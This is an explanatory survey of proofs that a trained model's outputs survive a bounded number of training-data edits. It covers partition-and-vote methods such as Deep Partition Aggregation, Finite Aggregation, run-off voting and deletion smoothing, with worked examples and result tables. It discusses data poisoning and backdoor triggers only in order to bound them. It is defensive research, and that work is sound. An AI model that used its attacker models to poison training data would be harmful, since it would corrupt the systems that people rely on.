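# Certifying that learned outputs survive a bounded number of dataset edits

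## What the guarantee says and which edits it covers

Machine-learning systems learn from example data. A spam filter uses messages that users have marked as spam, and a bank's scoring model uses past loans. Adding, removing or altering even a few examples can change a system's outputs. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) describes an image that a simple classifier would read as the digit 4 if someone changed the labels of two training images out of thousands.

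A certificate of robustness to dataset edits is a mathematical proof that a particular output would stay the same under any set of edits up to a stated number. Most of the research comes from computer security, where the concern is data poisoning, the deliberate editing of training data to change what a model does. But the proofs hold whatever the reason for the edits. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) applies one method both to poisoning and to people withdrawing their records from a training set.

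### The definition

D denotes a dataset, and A denotes a procedure, meaning anything that maps a dataset to an output. In the loan case, D is the bank's file of past loans, each labeled with whether the borrower repaid. A trains a classifier on D, applies it to one new applicant and returns "approve" or "refuse". The new applicant is part of A rather than D, so A(D) is a single decision. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) made this view of training explicit in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*. They treated training and prediction together as one function of the training set, so they could use existing techniques for proving that a finished model is stable under changes to its input.

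The procedure A may select something rather than train it. For example, a company might run two finished models, X and Y, on a set D of 100 evaluation questions and adopt whichever does better on more of them. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies an algorithm that takes a set of pictures sharing a concept, such as crocodiles, and selects the small part of a neural network (a "circuit") that handles the concept. Replacing a few of the pictures with equally good ones may change which circuit the algorithm picks, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the circuit to explain how the network recognises crocodiles.

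A certificate of radius r for the output A(D) is a proof that

A(D′) = A(D) for every dataset D′ with dist(D, D′) ≤ r,

where dist counts edits. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, gave essentially this definition for classifiers, with a set of permitted datasets in place of the distance. The hard word in it is "every". In their toy example of 13 training points and at most two deletions, a brute-force check means training 92 models: 78 ways to remove two points, 13 ways to remove one, and the original. With 1,000 points and up to ten deletions the count is about 10²³. If the edits include insertions, the new examples can be anything at all and the list has no practical end. So the proof has to deal with all the datasets at once.

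The choice between X and Y can be certified by hand. Suppose X wins 56 of the 100 items and Y wins the other 44, a margin of 12. Deleting an item that X won lowers the margin by one, and so does inserting an item that Y wins. Substituting a Y win for an X win does both, so it lowers the margin by two, the most any single edit can. After any five edits the margin is therefore at least 2, and X is still the choice. Six substitutions can produce a tie at 50 to 50, and seven can reverse the choice at 49 to 51. The certified radius is five, or six if the company's rule is to stay with X on a tie.

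The proof covers all the possible datasets without listing them, because no edit moves the margin by more than two. Proofs by voting use much the same arithmetic, but with models trained on separate parts of the data instead of evaluation items.

### Counting edits

What a guarantee against five edits covers depends on what counts as an edit. Anani and colleagues use edit distance, in which an insertion, a deletion and a substitution each count as one. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses the symmetric difference, the number of examples that are in only one of the two datasets. Changing an image or its label therefore counts as two edits, because it removes the old example and inserts a new one.

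Other authors restrict the attacker. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, define several kinds of attacker, including one who may only replace examples and another who may only flip labels. Drews and colleagues consider only deletions. Sosnin and colleagues cover attackers who inject arbitrary points, and also attackers who can change the numbers inside an example by a bounded amount.

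| Way of counting | What costs one | Cost of replacing one example | Most edits that still leave X ahead (56 to 44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | An insertion, deletion or substitution | 1 | 5 |
| Symmetric difference | An insertion or deletion | 2 | 11 |
| Substitutions only | A substitution | 1 | 5 |
| Deletions only | A deletion | Not allowed | 11 |
| Label flips only | A changed label | Not allowed, unless only the label differs | 5 (regraded items) |
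| Small numerical changes | No count of examples; the size of the shift | Not allowed, unless old and new are close | No fixed answer |

The last column describes the same comparison in every row, so the comparison is no more robust in the rows with an 11 than in the rows with a 5.

Suppose D′ comes from D by removing u examples and adding v. The symmetric difference is then u + v. If order doesn't matter, the edit distance is the larger of u and v, because each removal can pair with an addition to make one substitution. A certificate for a symmetric difference of ρ therefore covers at least ρ/2 edits, rounded down. Conversely, a certificate for r edits covers any symmetric difference up to r, and up to 2r if D′ has as many examples as D.

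On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Levine and Feizi certify at least half of the test images against nine insertions or deletions, which covers four replacements of training images. Gao and colleagues also consider an attacker who may remove up to b examples and add up to b others. This attacker can reach exactly the datasets within edit distance b, so any result for this attacker also holds for one limited to edit distance b, and vice versa.

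A certificate for substitutions also covers label flips, since a flip is a substitution that keeps the input and changes the label. A certificate for label flips does not cover substitutions in general. With a variant of their method that assumes only the labels can be altered, Levine and Feizi certify half of the CIFAR-10 test images against more than 300 flips. Most of the difference between this figure and the nine insertions or deletions comes from assuming a weaker attacker.

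Certificates for substitutions and certificates for small numerical changes cannot be converted into each other. A certificate for five substitutions covers any change to five examples, however drastic, but no change to six. A certificate for small numerical changes may cover a slight shift in every example in the dataset but not the replacement of a single one. Levine and Feizi make this criticism of a method by Weber and colleagues, which adds up the distortion over all pixels of all training images. On a set of 13,007 images, the method's largest certificate covered a total change of two pixels.

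Some papers give the budget as a fraction of the dataset. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) lets the attacker corrupt a fraction η of the training examples. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) gives one headline result for a fraction, 0.5 percent poisoned data, and another for a count, a budget of nine. Comparing a fraction with a count requires multiplying the fraction by the size of the dataset. Five items are 5 percent of the company's evaluation set and 0.01 percent of a training set of 50,000.

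Edit distance is defined on sequences, so swapping two neighbouring examples counts as two edits, whereas the symmetric difference is defined on sets and ignores order. This difference doesn't matter for X and Y, because a tally is the same in any order. It doesn't matter for Anani and colleagues either, because they fix an arbitrary order only to define the distance, and their selection algorithms use only statistics that don't depend on order.

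Training often depends on the order of the examples. A neural network usually learns from small batches in sequence, and a different order gives a somewhat different network. Order also matters if a procedure cuts the list into consecutive blocks of 100 and trains one model per block. Inserting one example at the head of the list then pushes an example across every boundary, which changes the training data of every model. The attackers that Gao and colleagues define can all reorder the data without this counting as an edit, so their learner ignores position and assigns each example to a part of the data by its content, using a hash function (a rule that turns content into a number). Levine and Feizi also split by content, and then sort each part before training on it.

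### From total loss to single outputs

Research on poisoning attacks against classifiers dates from about 2012, and the early defences were designed against particular attacks. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) argued that a defence that stops known attacks may still fail against a new one, and looked for a bound that covers all attacks. In their setting, the attacker adds points amounting to some fraction of the clean data, and the defender removes outliers and fits a classifier to the rest. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang then compute an upper limit on the classifier's average loss (a measure of its error) over test data.

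The limit is approximate because it assumes that the training set is large enough for training error and test error to agree, and that removing outliers does not much change the model that the clean data would give. On MNIST-1-7, a set of handwritten ones and sevens, the certified limit on test error was 7 percent even with 30 percent poisoned data added, provided the outlier filter used the true centre of each class. None of the attacks tested raised the error above 4 percent. IMDB film reviews were much easier to attack, and 3 percent poisoned data raised the error from 12 to 23 percent.

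A limit of this kind is collective, meaning it covers average performance over all test inputs. It does not protect the decision for any particular loan applicant, because an attacker can choose which applicants the model gets wrong while overall error stays at 7 percent.

Guarantees for single predictions began to appear around the end of 2019, with a tool by Drews and colleagues for decision trees, which classify by a chain of yes-or-no questions. Rosenfeld and colleagues followed in February 2020 with a label-flipping method, which they called the first "pointwise" certified defence against any kind of poisoning. Their claim is compatible with the earlier work because the decision-tree tool checks an existing learner, whereas a defence builds a new one that is easier to certify. Later in 2020, Levine and Feizi extended the guarantees to insertions and deletions for deep networks.

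Certificates for single predictions also give a collective guarantee. If 80 of 100 test predictions each have a certified radius of at least five, then all 80 stay unchanged on any dataset within five edits of the original. This guarantee allows for the other 20 all changing at once, which may be too pessimistic. An attacker might be able to change each of the 20 with a different set of edits, but must choose one edited dataset for all of them, and that dataset may change only some. A proof that covers all 100 predictions together can use this constraint to try to certify that more than 80 stay unchanged.

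### True radius and certified radius

Every output has a true radius, the largest r for which no set of r or fewer edits changes it. The certified radius is the radius that has been proved, and it cannot exceed the true radius. In the company's evaluation, the certified radius is five, and the true radius is also five because it is easy to list six substitutions that force a tie. For a trained network there is usually no such easy check, so a small certified radius may mean either that the output is fragile or that the proof is weak.

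Sosnin and colleagues define two terms from program verification. A sound method declares a property true only if it is true, and a complete method confirms the property whenever it is true. The tool of Drews and colleagues is sound but incomplete. It replaces exact quantities with ranges that are sometimes too wide, so it leaves some robust predictions unproved. The method of Sosnin and colleagues has the same limitation. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) claims the first general framework that is both sound and complete for ordinary, unmodified training. A complete method can in principle bring the certified radius up to the true one.

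Papers also report the number under conventions that differ by one. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* defines robustness as the minimum number of label changes that produces the prediction the attacker wants, which is the smallest harmful number. Levine and Feizi report the largest safe number. Gao and colleagues define true robustness as the smallest damaging budget, and set it to zero if the prediction is already wrong, since no edits are needed to make it wrong.

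Levine and Feizi's certificate is certain because it counts the votes of a fixed collection of models. Smoothing runs a procedure on many randomly altered copies of its input and returns the most frequent output. Its certificate depends on a probability that nobody can compute exactly for a neural network, so users estimate that probability by sampling, and the certificate holds with confidence 1 − α. With α = 0.001, a certification run has at most a one in a thousand chance of drawing a misleading sample and issuing a radius that is too large. Otherwise, the radius holds against every set of edits within it, however the attacker chooses them.

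More samples raise the confidence, but only infinitely many would bring it to 100 percent, as Rosenfeld (2020) notes in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*. For linear classifiers under label flips, Rosenfeld and colleagues replaced the sampling with an analytical bound, so the certificate holds with certainty. Where sampling remains, the chance of at least one false certificate grows with the number of certificates. Someone who certifies 5,000 parts of a network separately at α = 0.001 could get up to five false certificates on average, and would need a smaller α if all 5,000 have to hold together.

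### Unchanged and correct

The guarantee does not mean that the output is correct. As Rosenfeld puts it, "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways". Balcan and colleagues give the extreme example of a learner that ignores its data and always answers "negative". It is certifiably stable against any number of edits but wrong about every positive case.

The choice of X over Y is a milder example. No five edits can change it, but if the two models were equally good and a coin toss decided each item, one would still lead by 12 or more in about 27 percent of such evaluations. The certificate applies to these 100 questions and datasets close to them. Predicting whether X will do better on next year's questions requires statistical inference.

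The learner that Balcan and colleagues describe returns a label and a number η, and guarantees that the label is correct if the attacker has corrupted at most a fraction η of the training examples and the true rule linking inputs to labels belongs to a class fixed in advance. The second condition is a substantial assumption, which a stability certificate does not need. When the learner cannot support such a guarantee, it abstains, meaning that it gives no guaranteed answer. A learner that always abstained would be safe but useless, like the one that always answers "negative".

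Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs whose prediction is both correct and certified at a given radius. This is a fair summary of a system on a labelled test set. The correct answer for a new loan applicant is not yet known, so the prediction can be certified as stable at that radius but not checked for correctness.

### What stays fixed, and data that are already bad

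In the definition, only the dataset D varies. The training procedure A is fixed, including its code, its hyperparameters (settings a developer chooses before training, such as the number of training passes), and the random seed that determines a network's starting weights. Retraining with a new seed is a different procedure, so the old certificate does not cover it. Levine and Feizi fix the seeds in their experiments for this reason.

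Gao and colleagues distinguish an attacker who can tailor the edits to the learner's randomness from a weaker one who faces a learner that draws fresh randomness when it retrains. Against the weaker attacker, the guarantee concerns the average over those draws. For their certificates, Sosnin and colleagues assume an attacker with full knowledge of the architecture, the initial weights, the data and the hyperparameters.

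Any step that uses D must be part of A. A developer who filters the data or tunes hyperparameters on them, but certifies only the final training run, leaves out one way an edit can affect the output. The experiments of Steinhardt and colleagues suggest how large this effect can be. Their 7 percent limit for the handwritten digits relied on a filter that the attacker could not influence. When the filter had to estimate the class centres from the poisoned data, an attacker with the same 30 percent could manipulate the filter too, and raised the test error to 40 percent.

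The certificate does not require clean data to start from. Suppose an attacker has already made k edits to a clean file D₀, and the bank unknowingly holds the result, D. Since D is within k edits of D₀, D₀ is also within k edits of D. A certificate around D with a radius of at least k therefore covers D₀, and A(D₀) = A(D). The applicant gets the decision that the clean file would have produced, even though nobody knows which entries are forged. Drews and colleagues build this into their definition. Their permitted datasets are all those that remain after removing up to n examples, or "every training set the attacker could have possibly started from".

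If a certificate covers only one type of edit, insertions or deletions, it has to cover deletions when the attacker has already added examples. A certificate against further insertions would not help. The bound of Steinhardt and colleagues instead starts from a clean dataset and covers what an attacker might add, so computing it requires data that the defender already trusts.

If k is larger than r, the certificate is still true but no longer reassuring. For example, a model trained on a file with 1,000 forged loans might approve the forger with a certified radius of 50, which means that removing 50 entries would not be enough to reverse the approval. Because k cannot be determined from the proof, deciding whether a radius is large enough requires a separate estimate of what an attacker could plausibly have done, such as how many accounts one person could open.

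## Proofs from splitting the training set and taking a vote

The choice between models X and Y was easy to certify because each evaluation item counts once, so one edit can change the margin by at most two. Training a neural network gives no such limit, since a single example can affect every weight. Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) restores such a limit by training many networks on separate parts of the data and taking a vote among their predictions. The other methods in this section build on DPA.

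### How Deep Partition Aggregation works

The method first splits the training set into k disjoint parts, called shards. A hash function assigns each example to a shard. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and take the remainder. With k = 100, an image whose pixel values add up to 81,437 goes to shard 37.

The developer then trains one network on each shard, using the same ordinary learner (the base procedure) every time. Each of the k networks predicts a class for a new image, and the class with the most votes is the output. Ties go to the class that comes first in a fixed numbering.

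Training on one shard must not depend on the data in any other. The published training code that Levine and Feizi started from rescaled images with constants computed over the whole training set, so one extra image would have shifted those constants and changed the input to every network. They computed the constants within each shard instead.

### The vote-margin proof

Suppose two training sets differ by r insertions and deletions. Each inserted or deleted example belongs to exactly one shard, so at most r shards differ. Every other shard has the same examples, training code and random seed, so training produces the same network and the same vote, and therefore at most r of the k votes can change.

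The most damaging change is a network switching from the leading class to its rival. The leader loses one vote and the rival gains one, so the lead shrinks by two. A lead of at least 2r + 1 votes is therefore still at least 1 after r edits, and the output stays the same. A lead of exactly 2r is also enough if the leader would win a tie. The certified radius against one rival is

r = ⌊(votes for the leader − votes for the rival − t) / 2⌋,

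where t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if it would not, and the brackets mean rounding down. With several rivals, the smallest of these values is the certified radius.

The argument holds for any kind of network, whatever the inserted examples look like. It holds even if the attacker knows the hash function and targets particular shards, because each example goes into only one shard.

For example, suppose that 100 networks cast 61 votes for class A, 30 for B and 9 for C. After 15 insertions or deletions, the worst possible result is 46 to 45, and A still wins. A sixteenth could put B ahead 46 to 45, so the certified radius is 15.

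A substitution removes one example and inserts another, and the two may have different hash values. Seven substitutions can therefore change 14 votes, which leaves A ahead by 47 to 44, and an eighth can reverse the result. The vote thus certifies 15 insertions or deletions but only 7 substitutions. It still certifies 15 label flips, because the sum of the pixel values doesn't depend on the label, so a relabeled image stays in its shard.

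Making C win would take at least 26 changed votes, so a certificate against that error has a radius of 25. Work on generated text uses such targeted certificates.

### Why the shard must depend on content alone

Levine and Feizi allow any deterministic hash function whose value depends only on the example. Assigning examples by their position in the file breaks this rule. One insertion can then change every shard, as with the consecutive blocks of 100 described earlier, and the proof no longer applies.

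Training examples can safely be assigned to shards by their position in a list if the edits cannot change that position. In their variant for label flips, Levine and Feizi sort the images by pixel values and deal them out to the shards in turn. Changing labels does not affect the order. The shards also come out almost equal in size, which slightly improves the individual networks in most of their tests.

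The proof doesn't require the examples to be statistically independent. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies it to graphs, where the data are nodes and the links between them. Again, the value of one item must not affect which shard another item goes to.

The proof also covers many backdoors, which are behaviours planted through training data that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The networks vote on an image with a trigger as they do on any other test input. If networks trained on clean data would vote for the correct label by a wide enough margin, a few poisoned examples can't change the result. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, this assumes that the trigger does not already fool networks trained on clean data.

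### Accuracy and cost

The first results, from 2020, used small image networks, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and 43 kinds of German road sign (GTSRB). The median radius in the table is the largest number of insertions or deletions at which at least half of the test images are both correctly classified and certified.

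| Dataset | Shards | Images per shard (average) | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
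| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Even a unanimous vote of k networks has a radius of only about k/2. A large radius therefore requires many shards, which leaves fewer examples for each network. On the digits, a network trained on 50 images is right three times in four, and the vote corrects most of the remaining errors. On the photographs, networks trained on 50 images are right less than a quarter of the time. The vote gets fewer than half of the test images right, so there is no median radius to report.

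The loss of accuracy is much smaller if the attacker can change only labels. The networks can then share visual features learned from all the images without their labels. With CIFAR-10 split into 1,000 shards, the vote using these features was 89.0 percent accurate, and its median radius was 392 label flips. The proof would not hold for inserted images, because a single new image could alter the features that every network uses.

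Levine and Feizi took the idea furthest on 13,007 images of handwritten ones and sevens. They grouped the images into two clusters without using the labels and gave each shard a single labelled image. Each shard's "network" was just a rule matching its label to a cluster. The vote was 95.5 percent accurate. Every correct answer survived 5,952 label flips, or 45.8 percent of the training set, but few real problems separate so cleanly into two clusters.

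Training this many networks takes less time than might be expected, because each one has so little data. On a single graphics processor, the reported total training time for CIFAR-10 is about 75 minutes for 50 networks, about two and a half hours for 250, and about five hours for 1,000. The networks can also be trained in parallel. Prediction requires extra computation for as long as the system is in use, because every new image has to go through every network.

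A more data-efficient base learner would improve both accuracy and radius. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture holds, DPA with the most data-efficient base learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

### Finite Aggregation

DPA's certificate assumes that every edit takes a vote from the leading class. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, bound the damage more tightly by cutting the training set into smaller pieces and giving each piece to several networks. With k = 100 and a spreading factor d = 16, there are 1,600 pieces and 1,600 networks. Each network trains on 16 pieces, so it still uses about 1/100 of the data, and each piece goes to 16 networks.

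An edit now affects 16 networks, but there are also 16 times as many votes. If the votes split in the same proportions as before, A has 976, B has 480 and C has 144, so A leads by 496. In the worst case, all 16 affected networks switch from A to B, and the lead falls by 32. If every edit lowered the lead this much, the radius would be 15, as in DPA.

But the 16 networks will usually disagree. Suppose 10 of them vote for A, 5 for B and 1 for C. Switching the 10 votes for A to B cuts A's lead by 20, and switching the vote for C to B cuts it by 1. The other 5 votes are already for B, so the lead falls by 21 rather than 32. If the votes split this way for every piece, A would survive 23 edits.

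An attacker can choose the most damaging pieces, so the certificate adds up the damage from the worst r of them. Its radius in this example is between 15 and 23, depending on how evenly A's voters are spread over the pieces. It is never lower than the radius DPA's formula gives for the same votes.

The gains in the experiments were modest. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, the new formula raised the radius for 38 percent of test images, by an average of 1.2 edits. On MNIST with k = 1,200 and the same d, it raised the radius for 58 percent, by an average of 18. Accuracy on clean data hardly changed, since each network had as much data as before. But d = 32 requires training and running 32 times as many networks.

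### Run-Off Election

In the 61–30–9 vote, the nine networks that chose C don't add to A's lead over B. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) makes use of such networks by adding a second round of voting. Each network scores every class and normally votes for the one it scores highest. The first round picks the two classes with the most votes. In the second, every network votes for whichever of those two it scores higher.

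If all nine networks that chose C score A above B, the second round ends 70 to 30. B then needs 20 changed votes to tie with A, compared with 16 to overtake A in the plain vote.

The certificate also has to rule out less direct attacks. One is to eliminate A in the first round by getting both B and C past it, which would take at least 28 edits here. Another is to get C past B in the first round, which takes about 11 edits, and then past A in the second. If half of B's 30 networks score A above C, A would lead C by 76 to 24 in the second round, and C would need 26 changed votes. The direct attack still needs the fewest edits, so the radius rises from 15 to 19.

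The second round can also reduce the radius. If the nine networks had all scored B above A, the result would be 61 to 39 and the radius would fall to about 10. Rezaei and colleagues also found slightly lower accuracy on clean data, because networks that are wrong about an image now take part in the final decision. At larger radii, the gains outweighed this loss.

The next table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the papers of 2022 and 2023. The edits are insertions or deletions.

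| Method | Data per network | Networks | 10 edits | 20 edits | 50 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 1/50 | 50 | 46.4% | 19.4% | 0 |
| Finite Aggregation | 1/50 | 1,600 | 50.3% | 19.9% | 0 |
| DPA with run-off | 1/50 | 50 | 49.1% | 21.3% | 0 |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 1/50 | 1,600 | 52.6% | 22.0% | 0 |
| DPA | 1/250 | 250 | 44.3% | 34.0% | 13.6% |
| Finite Aggregation | 1/250 | 4,000 | 46.5% | 37.6% | 15.8% |
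| DPA with run-off | 1/250 | 250 | 46.1% | 37.9% | 17.5% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 1/250 | 4,000 | 48.3% | 40.7% | 20.5% |

Without the run-off, accuracy on clean data was about 70 percent with 50 shards (the upper half of the table) and 56 percent with 250 (the lower half). The zeros follow from the limit of k/2, which is 25 when k = 50. The choice of k matters more than the choice of method. Using 250 shards lowers clean accuracy by 14 points, but at 20 edits it gives much higher certified accuracy than 50 shards with any of the four methods.

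The run-off requires no extra training. For k = 250, Rezaei and colleagues trained the DPA networks in about 3 hours, while Finite Aggregation with d = 16 took 47.3 hours. DPA with a run-off did slightly better than plain Finite Aggregation at 20 edits or more.

Rezaei and colleagues also tried training several networks on each shard with different random seeds and averaging their scores. One result is hard to believe. With 50 shards and a run-off, reported certified accuracy at 20 edits rose from 27.5 percent with 16 networks per shard to 47.6 percent with 32. Training noise can't explain the jump, since repeated runs of plain DPA varied by only about 0.2 points. On the road signs, the same doubling changed the result by less than half a point. Their largest claimed improvement, more than 27 points over Finite Aggregation, is based on this setting and needs independent replication.

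*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) still describes DPA, Finite Aggregation and Run-Off Election as the state of the art for general edits.

### One budget for many test inputs

The certified accuracies above are calculated as if the attacker could choose a different edited dataset for each test image, with the full edit budget each time. A collective certificate uses the fact that a real attacker has to choose one edited dataset for all the images.

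Suppose there are four shards and two test images, and the leading class wins ties. On the first image, shards 1 and 2 vote for the leader, and shards 3 and 4 each vote for a different rival. On the second image, shards 3 and 4 vote for the leader, and shards 1 and 2 each vote for a different rival. One edit to shard 1 or 2 can change the first prediction, and one edit to shard 3 or 4 can change the second, so neither prediction can be certified against one edit. But no single edit can change both, so at least one prediction will survive.

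To compute a collective certificate, one looks for the set of r shards whose corruption would change the most predictions. This is easy for a single edit, because one can try each shard in turn. With 50 shards and ten edits, there are more than ten billion possible sets. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022) breaks the problem into smaller parts to solve it faster. Its certificates are for bagging, which trains each network on a random sample of the data. They include the one-image certificate as a special case.

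Wang and colleagues measured the benefit for one insertion or deletion. For DPA on CIFAR-10 with 50 shards, 67.9 percent of test images were correct and individually certified, while the collective calculation guaranteed an accuracy of 68.8 percent. On MNIST there was no difference. The CIFAR-10 gap is small, but a single edit leaves little room for a larger one because clean accuracy was only 70.2 percent. The constraint could matter more at larger budgets, where more predictions lose their individual certificates.

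### Can one bad example control a whole shard?

DPA's proof assumes that a single edit to a shard can dictate its vote. This is plausible for a shard of 20 images but seems pessimistic for one of 5,000. Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested the assumption for label flips.

Their method, EnsembleCert, first works out how many labels an attacker would have to flip in each shard to make its network vote for each class. It then finds the fewest total flips that would change the overall result. In the 61–30–9 example, B needs 16 of A's votes to win. If changing each vote takes three flips, the attacker needs 48, and the certified radius is 47 instead of 15. If one flip is enough in every shard, the method gives the same radius as DPA.

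For a neural network, it is usually hard to calculate how many training labels an attacker must flip to change its vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues get around this by using networks of infinite width, which are mathematically equivalent to a simpler kind of model. With two classes, the prediction is the sign of a weighted sum of the training labels, where each label's weight depends on how its training image relates to the test image. The best attack flips the labels that contribute most to the current prediction, largest first, until the sum changes sign. With more than two classes, the number of flips needed to change the vote to a particular class has no such simple solution, but the upper and lower bounds they compute are nearly equal.

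With strong regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model from fitting individual labels too closely), splitting the data into more shards made the vote less robust. For correctly classified images, the median radius fell from 219 label flips with 10 shards to 173 with 1,000 on CIFAR-10, and from 356 with 12 shards to 82 with 1,200 on MNIST.

Splitting the data can reduce the number of flips an attacker needs, because the attacker can ignore the shards that aren't needed for a majority. Suppose a learner just counts labels, and all 900 labels are A. If it counts them all together, an attacker must flip 451 labels to change the result. If the labels are in nine shards of 100, the attacker needs a bare majority in only five shards, which takes 5 × 51 = 255 flips. A party can win most of the districts in an election with a minority of the votes in the same way. With 900 shards of one label each,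 the number goes back up to 451.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certified single models trained on all the data. On CIFAR-10, such a model still had some certified accuracy at 1,000 label flips, or 2 percent of the training set. A vote of 1,000 shards under DPA's rule can't certify a prediction against more than about 500 flips. In their comparisons on several datasets, the single model had clearly higher certified accuracy than a vote of models of the same kind.

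The assumption does hold for fragile models. With very weak regularisation, a few flips could change the output of even a network trained on a large shard, and the median radius on CIFAR-10 grew almost in proportion to the number of shards. So splitting helps when the base procedure is easily swayed, but can hurt when it is already robust.

Levine and Feizi's median of 392 flips on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 shards rather than ten, is higher than the newer result of 219, even though their median counts misclassified images against the method. The two experiments used different learners on top of similar image features, so the newer result is best read as a comparison between different numbers of shards for one kind of model.

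It is also unclear how far the finding extends to ordinary networks, because the equivalence is exact only at infinite width. For finite networks, Mohgaonkar and colleagues applied the looser bounds of Sosnin and colleagues to linear models with a small number of shards. These bounds also gave a substantially higher certified accuracy than DPA's rule, but the computation was too slow for larger tests.

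In all of these experiments, the attacker can flip labels but can't change the images. An inserted example can have any content, and may affect a network far more than a wrong label on an existing image. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, efficiently calculating how many edits it takes to change a vote is still an open problem when the attacker can alter the images. For insertions and deletions, the certificates in this section therefore still count every edited shard as lost.

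## Proofs from random deletion and added noise

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) limits each example's influence by putting it in a single shard. Another way is to train many models on random subsets of the data and combine their predictions by vote, so that each example is missing from most training runs. If nearly all the models agree, a few edits cannot have decided the result.

### Smoothing by deletion

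In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) developed a form of smoothing that only deletes elements of its input. They designed it for malware detection, where the input is a program file and its elements are bytes, but their theorem holds for any function of a sequence. The sequence can therefore be a list of training examples, and the function can train a model on the list and make one prediction. Anani and colleagues use this kind of smoothing to select circuits.

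A run drops each example independently with probability p and applies the base procedure to the rest. The smoothed procedure returns the most frequent output over many runs. Let μ be the probability that a single run gives this output.

The base procedure must depend only on the remaining examples and their order, not on their positions in the original file. Inserting an example at the start of the file then does not affect the runs that drop it.

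### The deletion certificate

Suppose an attacker replaces r examples in D to produce D′, leaving the other positions unchanged. A run drops all r affected positions with probability p^r, whether it starts from D or D′. In these runs, the remaining examples have the same distribution for both lists, and so do the outputs.

On D, the leading output has total probability μ. At most 1 − p^r of this can come from runs in which an affected example remains. At least μ − (1 − p^r) must therefore come from runs that drop all r, and these runs contribute the same amount on D′. In the worst case, every other run on D′ gives a rival output. The leading output still has a probability of at least

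μ − 1 + p^r.

An output with more than half the probability wins against any number of rivals. The output is therefore safe if p^r is greater than 1.5 − μ, and the certified radius is

r = ⌊log(1.5 − μ) / log p⌋.

(If the ratio is a whole number, the bound allows a tie at that radius, so the leading output must win ties.)

With μ = 0.95, p^r must exceed 0.55. If p = 0.6, the radius is 1, because p^r is 0.6 for one edit and 0.36 for two. If p = 0.99, the radius is 59, because 0.99^59 is 0.553 and 0.99^60 is 0.547. Even with perfect agreement (μ = 1), the radius is only log 0.5 / log p, rounded down, which is 1 at p = 0.6 and 68 at p = 0.99. A large radius therefore requires a base procedure that works on a small fraction of the data.

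### Insertions alone and deletions alone

If the attacker can only insert examples, the runs on D′ that drop all r insertions are the same as runs on D. The leading output's probability is therefore at least p^r × μ, so the radius is ⌊log(0.5/μ) / log p⌋.

If the attacker can only delete examples, a run on D that drops the r deleted examples is left with D′. Other outputs have a total probability of 1 − μ on D. Even if they all occur in runs that drop those r examples, their total probability on D′ is at most (1 − μ)/p^r. This bound stays below half up to a radius of ⌊log(2(1 − μ)) / log p⌋.

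Huang and colleagues count edits from the altered sequence back to the original, so insertions and deletions are swapped in their table of formulas. They also prove that, for a given number of edits, substitutions lower the bound the most, so the formula for substitutions covers every mixture of edits.

| Deletion probability p | Data left in each run | Any edits, μ = 0.95 | Insertions only, μ = 0.95 | Deletions only, μ = 0.95 | Any edits, μ = 1 |
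|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5 | 6 | 21 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 11 | 12 | 44 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 59 | 63 | 229 | 68 |

The figures for deletions matter when an attacker may already have planted examples in the data. With p = 0.99 and μ = 0.95, if the attacker planted at most 229 examples, the prediction is the same as the clean data would have given.

### Estimating the agreement

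With n examples there are 2^n possible sets of survivors, so Huang and colleagues estimate μ from a limited number of random runs (Monte Carlo sampling). They use a first batch of runs to identify the most frequent output. They then count how often that output occurs in a fresh batch and use a standard binomial formula to convert the count into a lower confidence bound on μ. Using the first batch for both steps would favour an output that occurred unusually often in it by chance. If the bound is not above half, the method abstains.

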